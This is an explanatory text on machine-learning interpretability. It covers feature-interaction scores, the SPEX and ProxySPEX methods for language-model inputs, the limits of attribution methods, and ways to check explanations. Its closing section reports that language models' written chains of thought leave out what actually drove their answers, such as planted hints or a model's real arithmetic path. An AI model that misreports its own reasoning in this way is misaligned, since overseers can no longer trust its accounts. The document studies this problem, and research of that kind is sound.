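Shapley-Taylor avoids this oddity by giving each feature only its effect when added to the baseline alone, which is 0 here. All higher-order effects go to the pairs. To score a pair, the method puts the features in random order, computes the pair's second-order difference with only the features that precede both present, and averages over the orders. Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that no other index satisfies their five conditions. One condition is that a pure interaction among many features must not contribute to the scores of smaller groups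 unless those groups are the largest ones reported. They acknowledge that when pairs are the largest groups reported, the pair scores mix two-way effects with higher-order ones.

Faith-Shap fits scores for features and pairs so that their sums come as close as possible to v over all sets of features, using the same weights as KernelSHAP. *Faith-Shap* (2022) supports this choice with a game in which extra players bring diminishing returns. Faith-Shap gives each pair in the game −0.091, which correctly shows that players reduce each other's contributions, while Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1.

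Shapley-Taylor suits a reader who wants to know what each feature does by itself, while Faith-Shap is better for someone who will use the scores to guess the model's output for other combinations. Neither would show that the 60 depends on all four factors, so whoever prepares the explanation should compare the sums with the model's real outputs. An error of 18 or 30 for customers with three factors shows that pairs aren't enough.

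### The same score for opposite behaviour

Even an exact interaction score doesn't show how the features work together. Oh gives an example with two features, each equally likely to be high or low. An OR model outputs 1 if at least one feature is high, and an AND model outputs 1 only if both are. Missing features take random values.

| | OR model, both features high | AND model, first high, second low |
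|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| v(first) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(second) | 1 | 0 |
| v(both) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |

The first feature adds little in the OR model because the second is already enough, and it adds nothing in the AND model because the second blocks it. Someone deciding what to change would need to know which is the case.

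Oh's method distinguishes them by comparing three average effects. A is the feature's standalone effect, the change in the prediction when a random customer receives this feature's value. B is its effect in context, the change when the feature's value replaces a random one while this customer's other features stay as they are. C is the effect of giving a random customer all of this customer's other features. The interaction is D = B − A, so it covers everything else in the model at once, and the user doesn't have to know which feature is the partner. Oh then applies these rules in order:

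| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both too small to matter |
| Standalone | A and B are nearly equal |
| Reversed | A and B both matter but have opposite signs |
| Amplified | B is larger than A, ignoring signs |
| Redundant | B is smaller than A, and C makes up for at least half of the loss |
| Gated | B is smaller than A, and C doesn't make up for it |

By default, an effect is too small to matter if it is at most a tenth of the standard deviation of the predictions, which for the insurer is about 0.9. The labels for the insurer's four kinds of customer are:

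| Customer | Smoking status, A → B | Label | BMI, A → B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, BMI under 30 | −4 → −2 | Redundant | −3 → −1 | Redundant |
| Non-smoker, BMI 30 or more | −4 → −6 | Amplified | 3 → 1 | Gated |
| Smoker, BMI under 30 | 16 → 8 | Gated | −3 → −11 | Amplified |
| Smoker, BMI 30 or more | 16 → 24 | Amplified | 3 → 11 | Amplified |

For a smoker with a BMI under 30, the low BMI halves smoking's usual effect. For a non-smoker with a BMI under 30, either fact alone rules out the extra 20, so each matters less when the other is known. A single product term in the formula produces these kinds of interaction, so the kind depends on the customer as well as the model.

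### How well the labels and scores work

Oh tested the method on artificial data with eight features and known interactions, such as one product, two separate products, an exclusive-or, and a pair that interacts only when a third feature is high. Oh ran each method on the true functions and then on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks fitted to noisy samples. On the true functions, every method found essentially all of the interacting pairs. The table shows the results for the fitted models. If a function has k interacting pairs, the score is the share of the method's k top-ranked pairs that truly interact.

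| Method | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII, per prediction | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SHAP interaction values, per prediction | 0.91 | 0.91 | not available |
| Oh's pair score, per prediction | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| H-statistic, whole model | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

Ranking pairs for a whole model should be easier than ranking them for each prediction, and the other three methods all reached 1.00 when Oh averaged their scores over predictions. This makes the H-statistic's sharp drop on XGBoost and neural networks surprising. Oh doesn't explain the drop, but Gao and Sun's finding about the denominator probably does, since fitted models contain many weak interactions between irrelevant features.

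Oh's method is thus slightly worse than k-SII at finding pairs, but it has an advantage in identifying the kind of interaction. When Oh tried to infer the kind from the size and sign of k-SII or SHAP interaction values, this never distinguished redundant cases from gated ones, and overall accuracy was about 50%. Oh's rules reached 86–88%, with 74% on redundant cases and 76% on gated ones. Similar rules worked about as well (88–91%) when applied to k-SII scores, with the other features' total attribution in place of C. The improvement therefore comes from checking what the other features do by themselves, which people who already use Shapley-based software can do without adopting Oh's way of computing the effects.

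The labels depend on the threshold. At the default, labels computed on fitted models matched those computed on the true functions in 95% of cases. At a tenth of the default, they matched in only 60–70%, because fitted models have many small irregularities that look like interactions.

On four real datasets, Oh looked for pairs of cases in which a feature had the same sign and SHAP values within 10% of each other. In 45–57% of these pairs, depending on the dataset, the feature had a different label in each case. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but it acted alone in one and was amplified by the wine's other properties in the other. The comparison left out inactive features and unstable labels, so the share may be different for features in general. Oh also didn't test whether the labels help people make better decisions.

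The results for the real insurance data closely resemble those for the invented insurer. Among smokers with a BMI of 30 or more, the interaction added an average of $7,198 to the effect of smoking, and among other smokers it subtracted an average of $8,804, compared with plus and minus $8,000 in the invented insurer's formula. Smoking and BMI had the strongest interaction, averaging $3,464, followed by age and number of children at $899. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and left everything else unchanged. The resulting changes had a correlation of 0.96 with the effects in context. The average for smokers with a high BMI comes from only seven people, so the exact amount is uncertain, but the change of sign fits the regressions on the same records.

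### Interactions that exist only in the model

All of these methods measure interactions in the model, so they also report interactions that exist only there. Suppose true costs were additive, 3 + 20S + 6B, and the insurer fitted a decision tree with only three endpoints. The tree would split first on smoking and then on BMI among non-smokers, because there are more of them than smokers. It would predict 3 or 9 for non-smokers and 26 for every smoker. The second-order difference would be 26 − 26 − 9 + 3 = −6, even though the costs have no interaction. A model can also miss a real interaction, as the insurer's linear model does.

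Correlated features can also create false interactions. If costs rise with the square of BMI, a model can approximate the curve by multiplying BMI by waist size, because the two are closely correlated. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions of this kind.

Models also pick up interactions from random noise. To find out how large these can be, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, use it to generate artificial data, train the full model on those data, and measure H² again. They repeat this many times to see whether the original H² is larger than chance would produce. Testing many pairs takes a lot of computing. Gao and Sun calculate that confirming three interactions among the 1,225 pairs of 50 features would need about 63,000 refits, if the test relies only on how the original value ranks among the artificial ones.

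Their own method, LENS, needs only two models, trained on separate parts of the data. For each pair of features, it computes the interaction column of the ANOVA table in both models and measures how much of the first model's pattern the second reproduces. It keeps a pair only if the reproduced part is statistically clear and large enough, by default at least 2% of the spread of the predictions. On ten benchmark functions, LENS with XGBoost found 91% of the interactions above that size and reported no false ones.

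Gao and Sun also applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies. In one split of the data, the strongest interaction was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern. The interaction between car age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it, because the regional differences each model found among new cars mostly didn't match. A developer who kept the five strongest pairs would have included this noise in the price. LENS kept about 12 of the 36 pairs on average, and adding those to an additive model gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36.

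Replication doesn't remove mistakes that both models share. A second tree with three endpoints, fitted to new data, would produce the same false −6. In one of Gao and Sun's tests, two features interacted and the data also contained a noisy copy of each. In 19 of 20 runs, LENS with XGBoost reported the true pair along with two pairs that involved copies. With neural networks, it reported the true pair alone in 56 of 60 runs. Trying a different type of model is therefore another useful check, though Gao and Sun haven't tested a version of LENS that compares two types.

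An invented interaction belongs in an explanation of a customer's premium, because the model used it, but it would be wrong to present it as a fact about health or driving.

### An order of work

Someone examining a new model doesn't need to apply every method to every pair. A reasonable order is:

1. **Screen the features.** Compute the average size of each feature's interaction with everything else, and keep the features with the largest values. In Oh's tests with up to 200 features, the top 12 always included all ten that interacted. With 50 features, screening cut the time per prediction from 41 seconds to 4. *SAILS* (2026) offers another way to find one feature's partners, by testing whether its local effect changes smoothly with each of the others, but its p-values are only a rough guide.
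2. **Measure the pairs that remain.** Use the numerator of H² for the whole model, or one of the Shapley-based indices for a single prediction, and state the baseline and scale. If the result will support a claim about the world, repeat the measurement on a model trained on separate data.
3. **Label the kind.** Compare each feature's effect alone with its effect in context, and check what the other features do without it.
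4. **Plot the joint effect.** A score can't show where in the data the interaction occurs.

A partial dependence plot, the usual plot for one feature, shows the average prediction at each of the feature's values. For smoking, the insurer's plot would rise from 6 to 26, although no actual customer's prediction rises by 20. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot instead draws a separate line for each customer, and here the lines would rise from 5 to 15 and from 7 to 37. Lines that aren't parallel are a strong sign of an interaction, as *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) notes. ICE plots can also reveal interactions that averages miss. For example, if two features had an interaction of +20 for men and −20 for women, and the groups were equally large, the average interaction would be zero.

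A heat map or table of the joint effect is the best way to show how a pair of features interacts. In the French data, it showed that most of the interaction between car age and brand came from a single cell, new cars of the brand coded B12. The raw records showed the same pattern, with 0.45 claims per policy-year for those cars, compared with 0.08 for older cars of the same brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. An actuary can investigate that cell, whereas a score for "age and brand" would not identify which cars to investigate.

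The insurer's joint plot has only four cells, with the values 5, 7, 15 and 37. For the smoker with a high BMI, the insurer can use the plot to replace the two separate scores with a more useful explanation: "Smoking adds $30,000 to your predicted cost. It would add $10,000 if your BMI were under 30."

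## Finding interactions among hundreds or thousands of inputs

The insurer's model has only one pair of features to check. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Its words form 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, and a model could respond to each differently. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of methods that score every group at about 20 inputs. Its own method handles about 1,000 because it searches for the few groups that matter without scoring the rest.

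### Masking and the Fourier transform

Researchers usually remove a word from a text by masking it, that is, replacing it with a placeholder token. In an image, they blur or blank out a patch. They then record one number from the model's output, such as the logit for "positive" when the model classifies a film review. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" changes the classification from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which don't show that the words are positive only in combination.

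As with Shapley values, let v(U) be the output when only the features in the set U are present. The Fourier transform turns these outputs into coefficients, one for each set of features T:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|T ∩ U| v(U), summed over all sets U

Here n is the number of features, and |T ∩ U| is the number of features in T that are present. Each coefficient is the average of all the outputs, with the sign flipped for those where an odd number of T's features are present. If absent features are 0, the insurer's outputs are 5 with neither feature, 15 with only smoking, 7 with only a high BMI and 37 with both.

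| Set T | Calculation | F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (5 + 15 + 7 + 37) / 4 | 16 |
| Smoking | (5 − 15 + 7 − 37) / 4 | −10 |
| High BMI | (5 + 15 − 7 − 37) / 4 | −6 |
| Both | (5 − 15 − 7 + 37) / 4 | 5 |

The same sign rule turns the coefficients back into predictions. For a smoker with a high BMI, the signs of −10 and −6 flip, which gives 16 + 10 + 6 + 5 = 37.

The last coefficient carries the interaction, and multiplying it by four gives the familiar 20. Shapley values ignore it. In terms of Fourier coefficients, the Shapley value of feature i is

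φᵢ = −2 Σ F(T) / |T|, summed over sets T that contain i and have an odd number of features

This gives 20 for smoking and 12 for BMI, as before, without using the pair's coefficient of 5. The additive model with the same two scores, 5 + 20S + 12B, has the coefficients 21, −10, −6 and 0. Kang and colleagues prove the formula for any number of features, so Shapley values always leave out the coefficients for pairs, groups of four and all other even-sized groups.

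The coefficients also show how much an explanation loses by leaving out interactions. The variance of the output over all masks is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant, which here is 100 + 36 + 25 = 161. The best additive explanation accounts for 136, or 84%. Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by this share, called R². An R² of 1 means the explanation predicts the output perfectly for randomly masked inputs, and a negative value means its predictions are less accurate than the average output would be.

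### SPEX: searching for a few large coefficients

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that those few involve small groups of inputs. It chooses its masks so that each calculation returns the sum of a set of coefficients.

Suppose the insurer ran its model only twice, once with both features present and once with both absent, and got outputs of 37 and 5. Their average is 21, which is the sum of the coefficients 16 and 5. Half their difference, (5 − 37)/2, is −16, which is the sum of the other two coefficients, −10 and −6. The two runs therefore give the totals of two pools of coefficients. With many features, each pool contains an enormous number of coefficients, but if only a few coefficients are large, many pools will contain just one large coefficient.

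To find out which group of words a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with some words flipped, masking those it had kept and keeping those it had masked. The pool's total changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the flipped words. SPEX flips words in combinations taken from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, because flipping one word at a time would take too many runs. For a text of 93 to 215 words, 40 combinations are enough. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other pools that contain it. This may leave another pool with only one large coefficient, which SPEX can then identify in the same way.

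The full procedure takes 31,488 runs for a text of that length and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992 words, so the number of runs grows slowly with length. For texts of 14 words or fewer, trying every possible mask would take fewer runs.

### ProxySPEX: using smaller groups to find larger ones

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten by using a further pattern, called hierarchy. If a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too.

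They measured this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, classifying film reviews and matching images to captions. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from the group and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. The smaller group was on the list more than 80% of the time. The models, DistilBERT and CLIP, are small by current standards and don't write text, so this is limited evidence about chatbots.

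ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Mask random sets of features and record the model's output for each mask. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which for 100 features is about 1,300 to 5,300.
2. Fit boosted decision trees that predict the output from the mask. These trees are the proxy. They suit hierarchical interactions because a tree first splits on one feature and then looks for others that matter within each branch.
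3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, and keep the largest.
4. Optionally, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs, if this predicts held-out masks better.

For the third step, suppose the insurer's tree splits on smoking and then on BMI. Among non-smokers, the outputs 5 and 7 give a constant of 6 and a BMI coefficient of −1. Among smokers, 15 and 37 give 26 and −11. Half the sum of the constants is 16, and half their difference is −10. Doing the same with the BMI coefficients gives −6 and 5. These are the four numbers in the table, and the calculation needed no further runs of the model.

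### How faithful the results are

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on DROP (questions that require counting or sorting facts in a paragraph) and on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles). They used DistilBERT for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions. The table gives the average R². The linear column shows the better of LIME and the Banzhaf value (a feature's average effect over all masks).

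| Input | SPEX | Linear | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP's very poor scores are weak evidence about its quality, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the output when half of the text is missing. The fair comparison is between SPEX and the linear method. SPEX scores higher throughout, but by only 0.04 on the DROP paragraphs, where both methods fail to explain about half of the variation.

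Butler and colleagues used the same three datasets and added MS-COCO, a collection of captioned images. (They give the size of the Llama models as 8 billion parameters in the main text but 3 billion in the appendix.) ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than Lasso, a sparse linear model, and the gap grew with more masks because Lasso stopped improving. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in runs because fitting the trees also takes time.

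On the reviews and captioned images, about 200 of the 2ⁿ possible coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full list. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that most interactions in language models are close to zero. But an R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variation unexplained, and some of that could come from many small interactions that a sparse method can't find.

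### An example: the harmless trolley

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time when asked whether it was true that "you should not pull the lever". SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

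These explanations lead to different predictions. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, while replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This suggests that the model matched the prompt to the famous puzzle and gave the usual answer. The test covers only one prompt, but it is better evidence than R² because the edited prompts were ordinary English.

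### Training images and attention heads

The same methods work on anything researchers can switch on and off. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to training data by treating each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as a feature. Masking an image meant training without it. The output was the network's margin on a test image, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

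The study looked for redundant training images, whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and synergistic ones, whose joint effect is larger. Redundant images were often near-duplicates. In one synergistic group, a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle together helped the network classify a car that shared a feature with each. The evidence is mostly visual, and the definition of synergy is imperfect, since it also picked out some redundant pictures of birds. The study was possible only because an earlier project had trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the images, which nobody could do with a large language model.

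Attention heads take much less computation to test, because switching one off doesn't require retraining. Butler and colleagues took the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switched off 5,000 random sets of them, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used ProxySPEX and Lasso to choose which heads to keep, based on these results. On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy in early, middle and late layers. With so few questions, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

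The coefficients also showed that heads in the first three layers contributed mostly independently, while interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, mattered more in later layers. Removing heads one at a time is therefore a less reliable way to judge the later layers.

Modeling interactions isn't always worth the extra computation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) also switched off random sets of heads, but assumed that their effects add up. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they found sets of five heads whose removal cut performance on a task by up to 60% while mostly preserving performance on other tasks. Their method was substantially more efficient than ProxySPEX on comparable tasks. An additive method is enough to find a few critical heads, but keeping only those heads gave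 poor results, so choosing a set of heads that work together is harder.

### A more accurate successor

ProxySPEX describes the trees, which may differ from the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, offer a correction in a method called ProxySHAP:

interaction in the model = interaction in the proxy + interaction in the proxy's errors

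Suppose the insurer's proxy predicted 33 instead of 37 for a smoker with a high BMI and was otherwise right. Its interaction would be 33 − 15 − 7 + 5 = 16. The errors would be 0, 0, 0 and 4, so their interaction would be 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. Adding the two interactions gives the correct value of 20.

With many features, the method has to estimate the second part from a sample, and the estimate can be noisy enough to make the result worse. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest groups. For groups of three among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million runs.

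ProxySHAP also calculates interactions directly from the trees' leaves, which is much faster than computing Fourier coefficients first and makes deeper trees practical. It works with more than 1,000 features, and across 54 datasets it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the tests favored ProxySHAP because they used boosted trees to explain other boosted trees, but it also had lower errors on neural networks. On CLIP, the uncorrected version gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the time.

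### When these methods fail

SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX can also fail if large groups of features matter but the smaller groups within them don't. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random groups of five features, with no effects from smaller groups, and ProxySPEX's trees did poorly on it. No single feature had any effect, so the trees had no good first split.

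Some rules are simple to state but not sparse in Fourier terms. The earlier model that adds 60 when a customer has all four risk factors has 16 coefficients, each of size 3.75. A rule that requires ten particular words has 1,024 small coefficients of equal size. Random masks that keep half the words would also leave all ten in place only about once in 1,024 runs, so a few thousand runs would hardly reveal the rule.

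A Möbius transform describes such a rule with a single term. For the insurer, its terms are 5, 10, 2 and 20, the numbers in the original formula. Kang and colleagues avoided it because it amplifies noise. The pair's term adds and subtracts four outputs, while the Fourier coefficient averages them. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues have since found a way to recover these terms with close to the minimum number of runs, using earlier results to choose each mask (*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, 2026). They demonstrated it on simulated network problems, not language models.

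Masking is a problem for every method here. A review with half its words missing is unlike anything people write, so a model may react to the missing words as well as to the meaning. R² can't detect this because it tests the explanation on more masked text. Editing the prompt is a useful check, as in the trolley example. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that explains unexpected behaviour through such edits, though covering thousands of combinations takes more effort with edits than with masks.

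All of these methods also need the output they explain to be a single number. For written answers, Kang and colleagues used the probability that the model would give its original answer to the masked prompt. If masking changed the answer from "A dog playing with a basketball" to "A dog with a ball", the score would fall even though the meaning had barely changed. A score based on similarity of meaning would avoid this but could give different interactions. A single number also can't show which words in the prompt affected which part of a long answer.

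Finally, people may not understand the results. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade several methods on five levels of evidence. They rate SPEX "partial" on three levels. They rate it "unaddressed" on whether different readers would understand its results in the same way and on whether new experiments have confirmed what it suggests. The low grades are more credible because Bin Yu co-authored SPEX. The assessment covers SPEX's use on HotpotQA, not the trolley test. On HotpotQA, SPEX often picked out the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer, but the annotators had not recorded how the facts fit together.

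## Checking that what is revealed is true and understood

An explanation can misdescribe the model, or a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation. How convincing the explanation sounds doesn't show whether either has happened. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) includes Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which convince a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that judging faithfulness, unlike plausibility, doesn't require human opinion. Developers can therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, but they have to test readers to find out what those readers understand.

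### What attribution scores can't reveal

Suppose a model has one input feature, t, and a customer's value of t is 1. One version of the model computes f(t) = t, and another computes g(t) = 4t − 3t². Both give 0 when t is 0 and 1 when t is 1, so with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give t a score of 1 in either version. But if t increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.77. A customer who knows only that t contributed +1 can't tell which way to change t to get a higher output.

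*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both.

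The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the customer's value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. For example, if the user cares about t between 0.9 and 1.1, a baseline of 0 qualifies. The theorem also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. It does not apply to the insurer's formula because S and B take only two values each.

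Now take any rule for deciding, from the scores alone, whether a model is rising or falling near the customer. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that it answers "falling". Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that it answers "rising". The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and answers "falling" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

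We can see why from f and g, which have the same score, so a rule has to treat them alike. If it answers "falling" with probability p, it is right about g with probability p and right about f with probability 1 − p. The full proof constructs such a pair for any two local behaviours and any score. It keeps each function's behaviour near the customer fixed and changes the function farther away until it has the required score.

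This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that scores mislead people half the time in practice. But scores also fail on models that aren't contrived. One example is models of the form ax² − x, where a comes from a standard bell curve, the customer's x is 1, and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8. The score is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2.78. The slope at 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive whenever a is above 0.5. The score therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which is the case for about 31% of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove an error rate of at least a quarter for a similar family of models.

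They also tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could have predicted which direction would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was near chance. The image result counts less against the methods because the features were single pixels, and few people use attributions to ask about one pixel.

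Their remedy is to test the model directly, for example by running it with t at 1.1 to see whether raising t would help. Such tests also produce the comparisons that the EU Court of Justice suggested giving people. Testing takes many more runs when the question involves many features at once. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels could take about 20,000 runs, for a 90% chance of detecting a response and no false alarms. Even that figure assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

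Attribution still has several uses despite the theorem. If the model is linear, the scores determine how it responds to any change. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not. An attribution also still correctly divides up a difference that has already occurred, so the insurer can tell a customer that it attributes $20,000 of the $27,000 above the average to smoking. Finally, scores help identify features to test. LIME's list of words from the newsgroup headers was valuable because someone could then delete "Posting" from a message and see whether the classification changed.

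### Checks on an explanation

A direct query settles one question about one case. Testing a whole ranking, or the method that produced it, takes more work.

The most common approach is a deletion test, in which the developer removes features in the order of the ranking and records how quickly the output approaches the baseline. For the smoker with a high BMI, removing smoking first takes the prediction from 37 to 7 and then to 5, while removing BMI first takes it to 15 and then to 5. The ranking with smoking first does better, as it should. The developer should also test some random rankings, because a steep drop means little without a comparison.

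Deletion tests check the order of the scores but not their size. Removing smoking, for example, lowers the prediction by 30, although its Shapley value is 20. The tests also favor methods that fill in missing features the same way they do, so marginal Shapley values were almost certain to win on the LendingClub applicants. With text and images, the output may also change just because the altered input looks unnatural, as with masking. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues avoided this by retraining an image model after each deletion, and found that several popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance. But retraining produces a different model, which may have learned to rely on the remaining pixels.

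A stricter check is to use the explanation to predict the model's outputs for masked inputs, as Kang and colleagues did with SPEX. The insurer's model has only four combinations of smoking status and BMI range, shown here with a non-smoker whose BMI is under 30 as the baseline.

| Features present | Model's output | Shapley values only (20 and 12) | Separate effects (10 and 2) plus interaction (20) |
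|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Smoking | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| High BMI | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| Both | 37 | 37 | 37 |

The Shapley values are off by 10 in two of the four rows, which gives an R² of 0.69. Adding the interaction raises R² to 1. For a long text, the developer should fit the explanation on some masks and test it on others, since an explanation with hundreds of terms can match the masks it was fitted on partly by chance.

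Some explanation methods produce attractive pictures that have little to do with the model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test to catch them, which replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and recomputes the explanation each time. If the explanation barely changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, which was popular for explaining image models, failed this test because it mostly traced the edges in the picture. Passing is weak evidence that an explanation is right, however, since a wrong one can also change when the weights do.

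Developers can also test an explanation method by planting a feature whose effect they know. The insurer could copy its records, add $50,000 to the cost of every customer whose form number ends in 7, and fit a new model with this digit as an extra input. It could then change the digit and see whether the model's prediction changes by $50,000. If it does, a sound method should give the digit a score of about $50,000 for a customer whose number ends in 7, compared with an otherwise identical customer whose number ends differently. For an image model, developers can add a small stamp to every training picture of one class. Planted features are usually stronger and simpler than natural ones, so a method that finds them may still miss subtler problems.

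When two methods disagree, the developer should first check that both use the same baseline and the same way of removing features. The developer should also match two other choices that Sarpong and Commey list, the path from the baseline to the input and which nearby inputs count. If the methods still disagree after that, running the model a few times usually shows why. For example, for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Moving x₂ from 3 to 2.9 changes nothing, which fits the Integrated Gradients result. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which fits the Shapley result. The person who wants the explanation has to say which of these changes they care about.

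Rankings should also be compared across retrained models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The cause is correlated features, because a model can rely on either of two features that carry the same information, and chance may decide which. They suggest training at least five models with different seeds and computing, for each pair of features,

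Z = average difference in importance / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of models)

Suppose that in five models, the importance of income minus the importance of debt is 3, −2, 4, −3 and 1. The average is 0.6, the standard deviation is 3.05, and Z is 0.44. A Z between −1.96 and 1.96 counts as a tie, so the developer shouldn't claim that either feature matters more. With XGBoost, the developer has to turn on random sampling of rows or columns first, because the default settings give the same model for every seed.

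Despite such a tie, each ranking may be faithful to its own model, and an applicant whom one model rejected needs that model's ranking. The test matters when someone uses a ranking to support a claim about what causes people to default.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Language models can also write out reasoning before they answer. Many people read this text, called a chain of thought, as a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out conditions for trusting it. The answer must depend on the written steps, and the text must mention every important cause, although it needn't describe every calculation. They also expect the steps to be logically sound if people are to learn from them.

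Models break these conditions in recognizable ways. A model may calculate the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the mistake, so it must have got 13 some other way. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have added the digits and carried the one, as schools teach, and left out its separate path for estimating the size of the sum.

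Most of the evidence comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint toward a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

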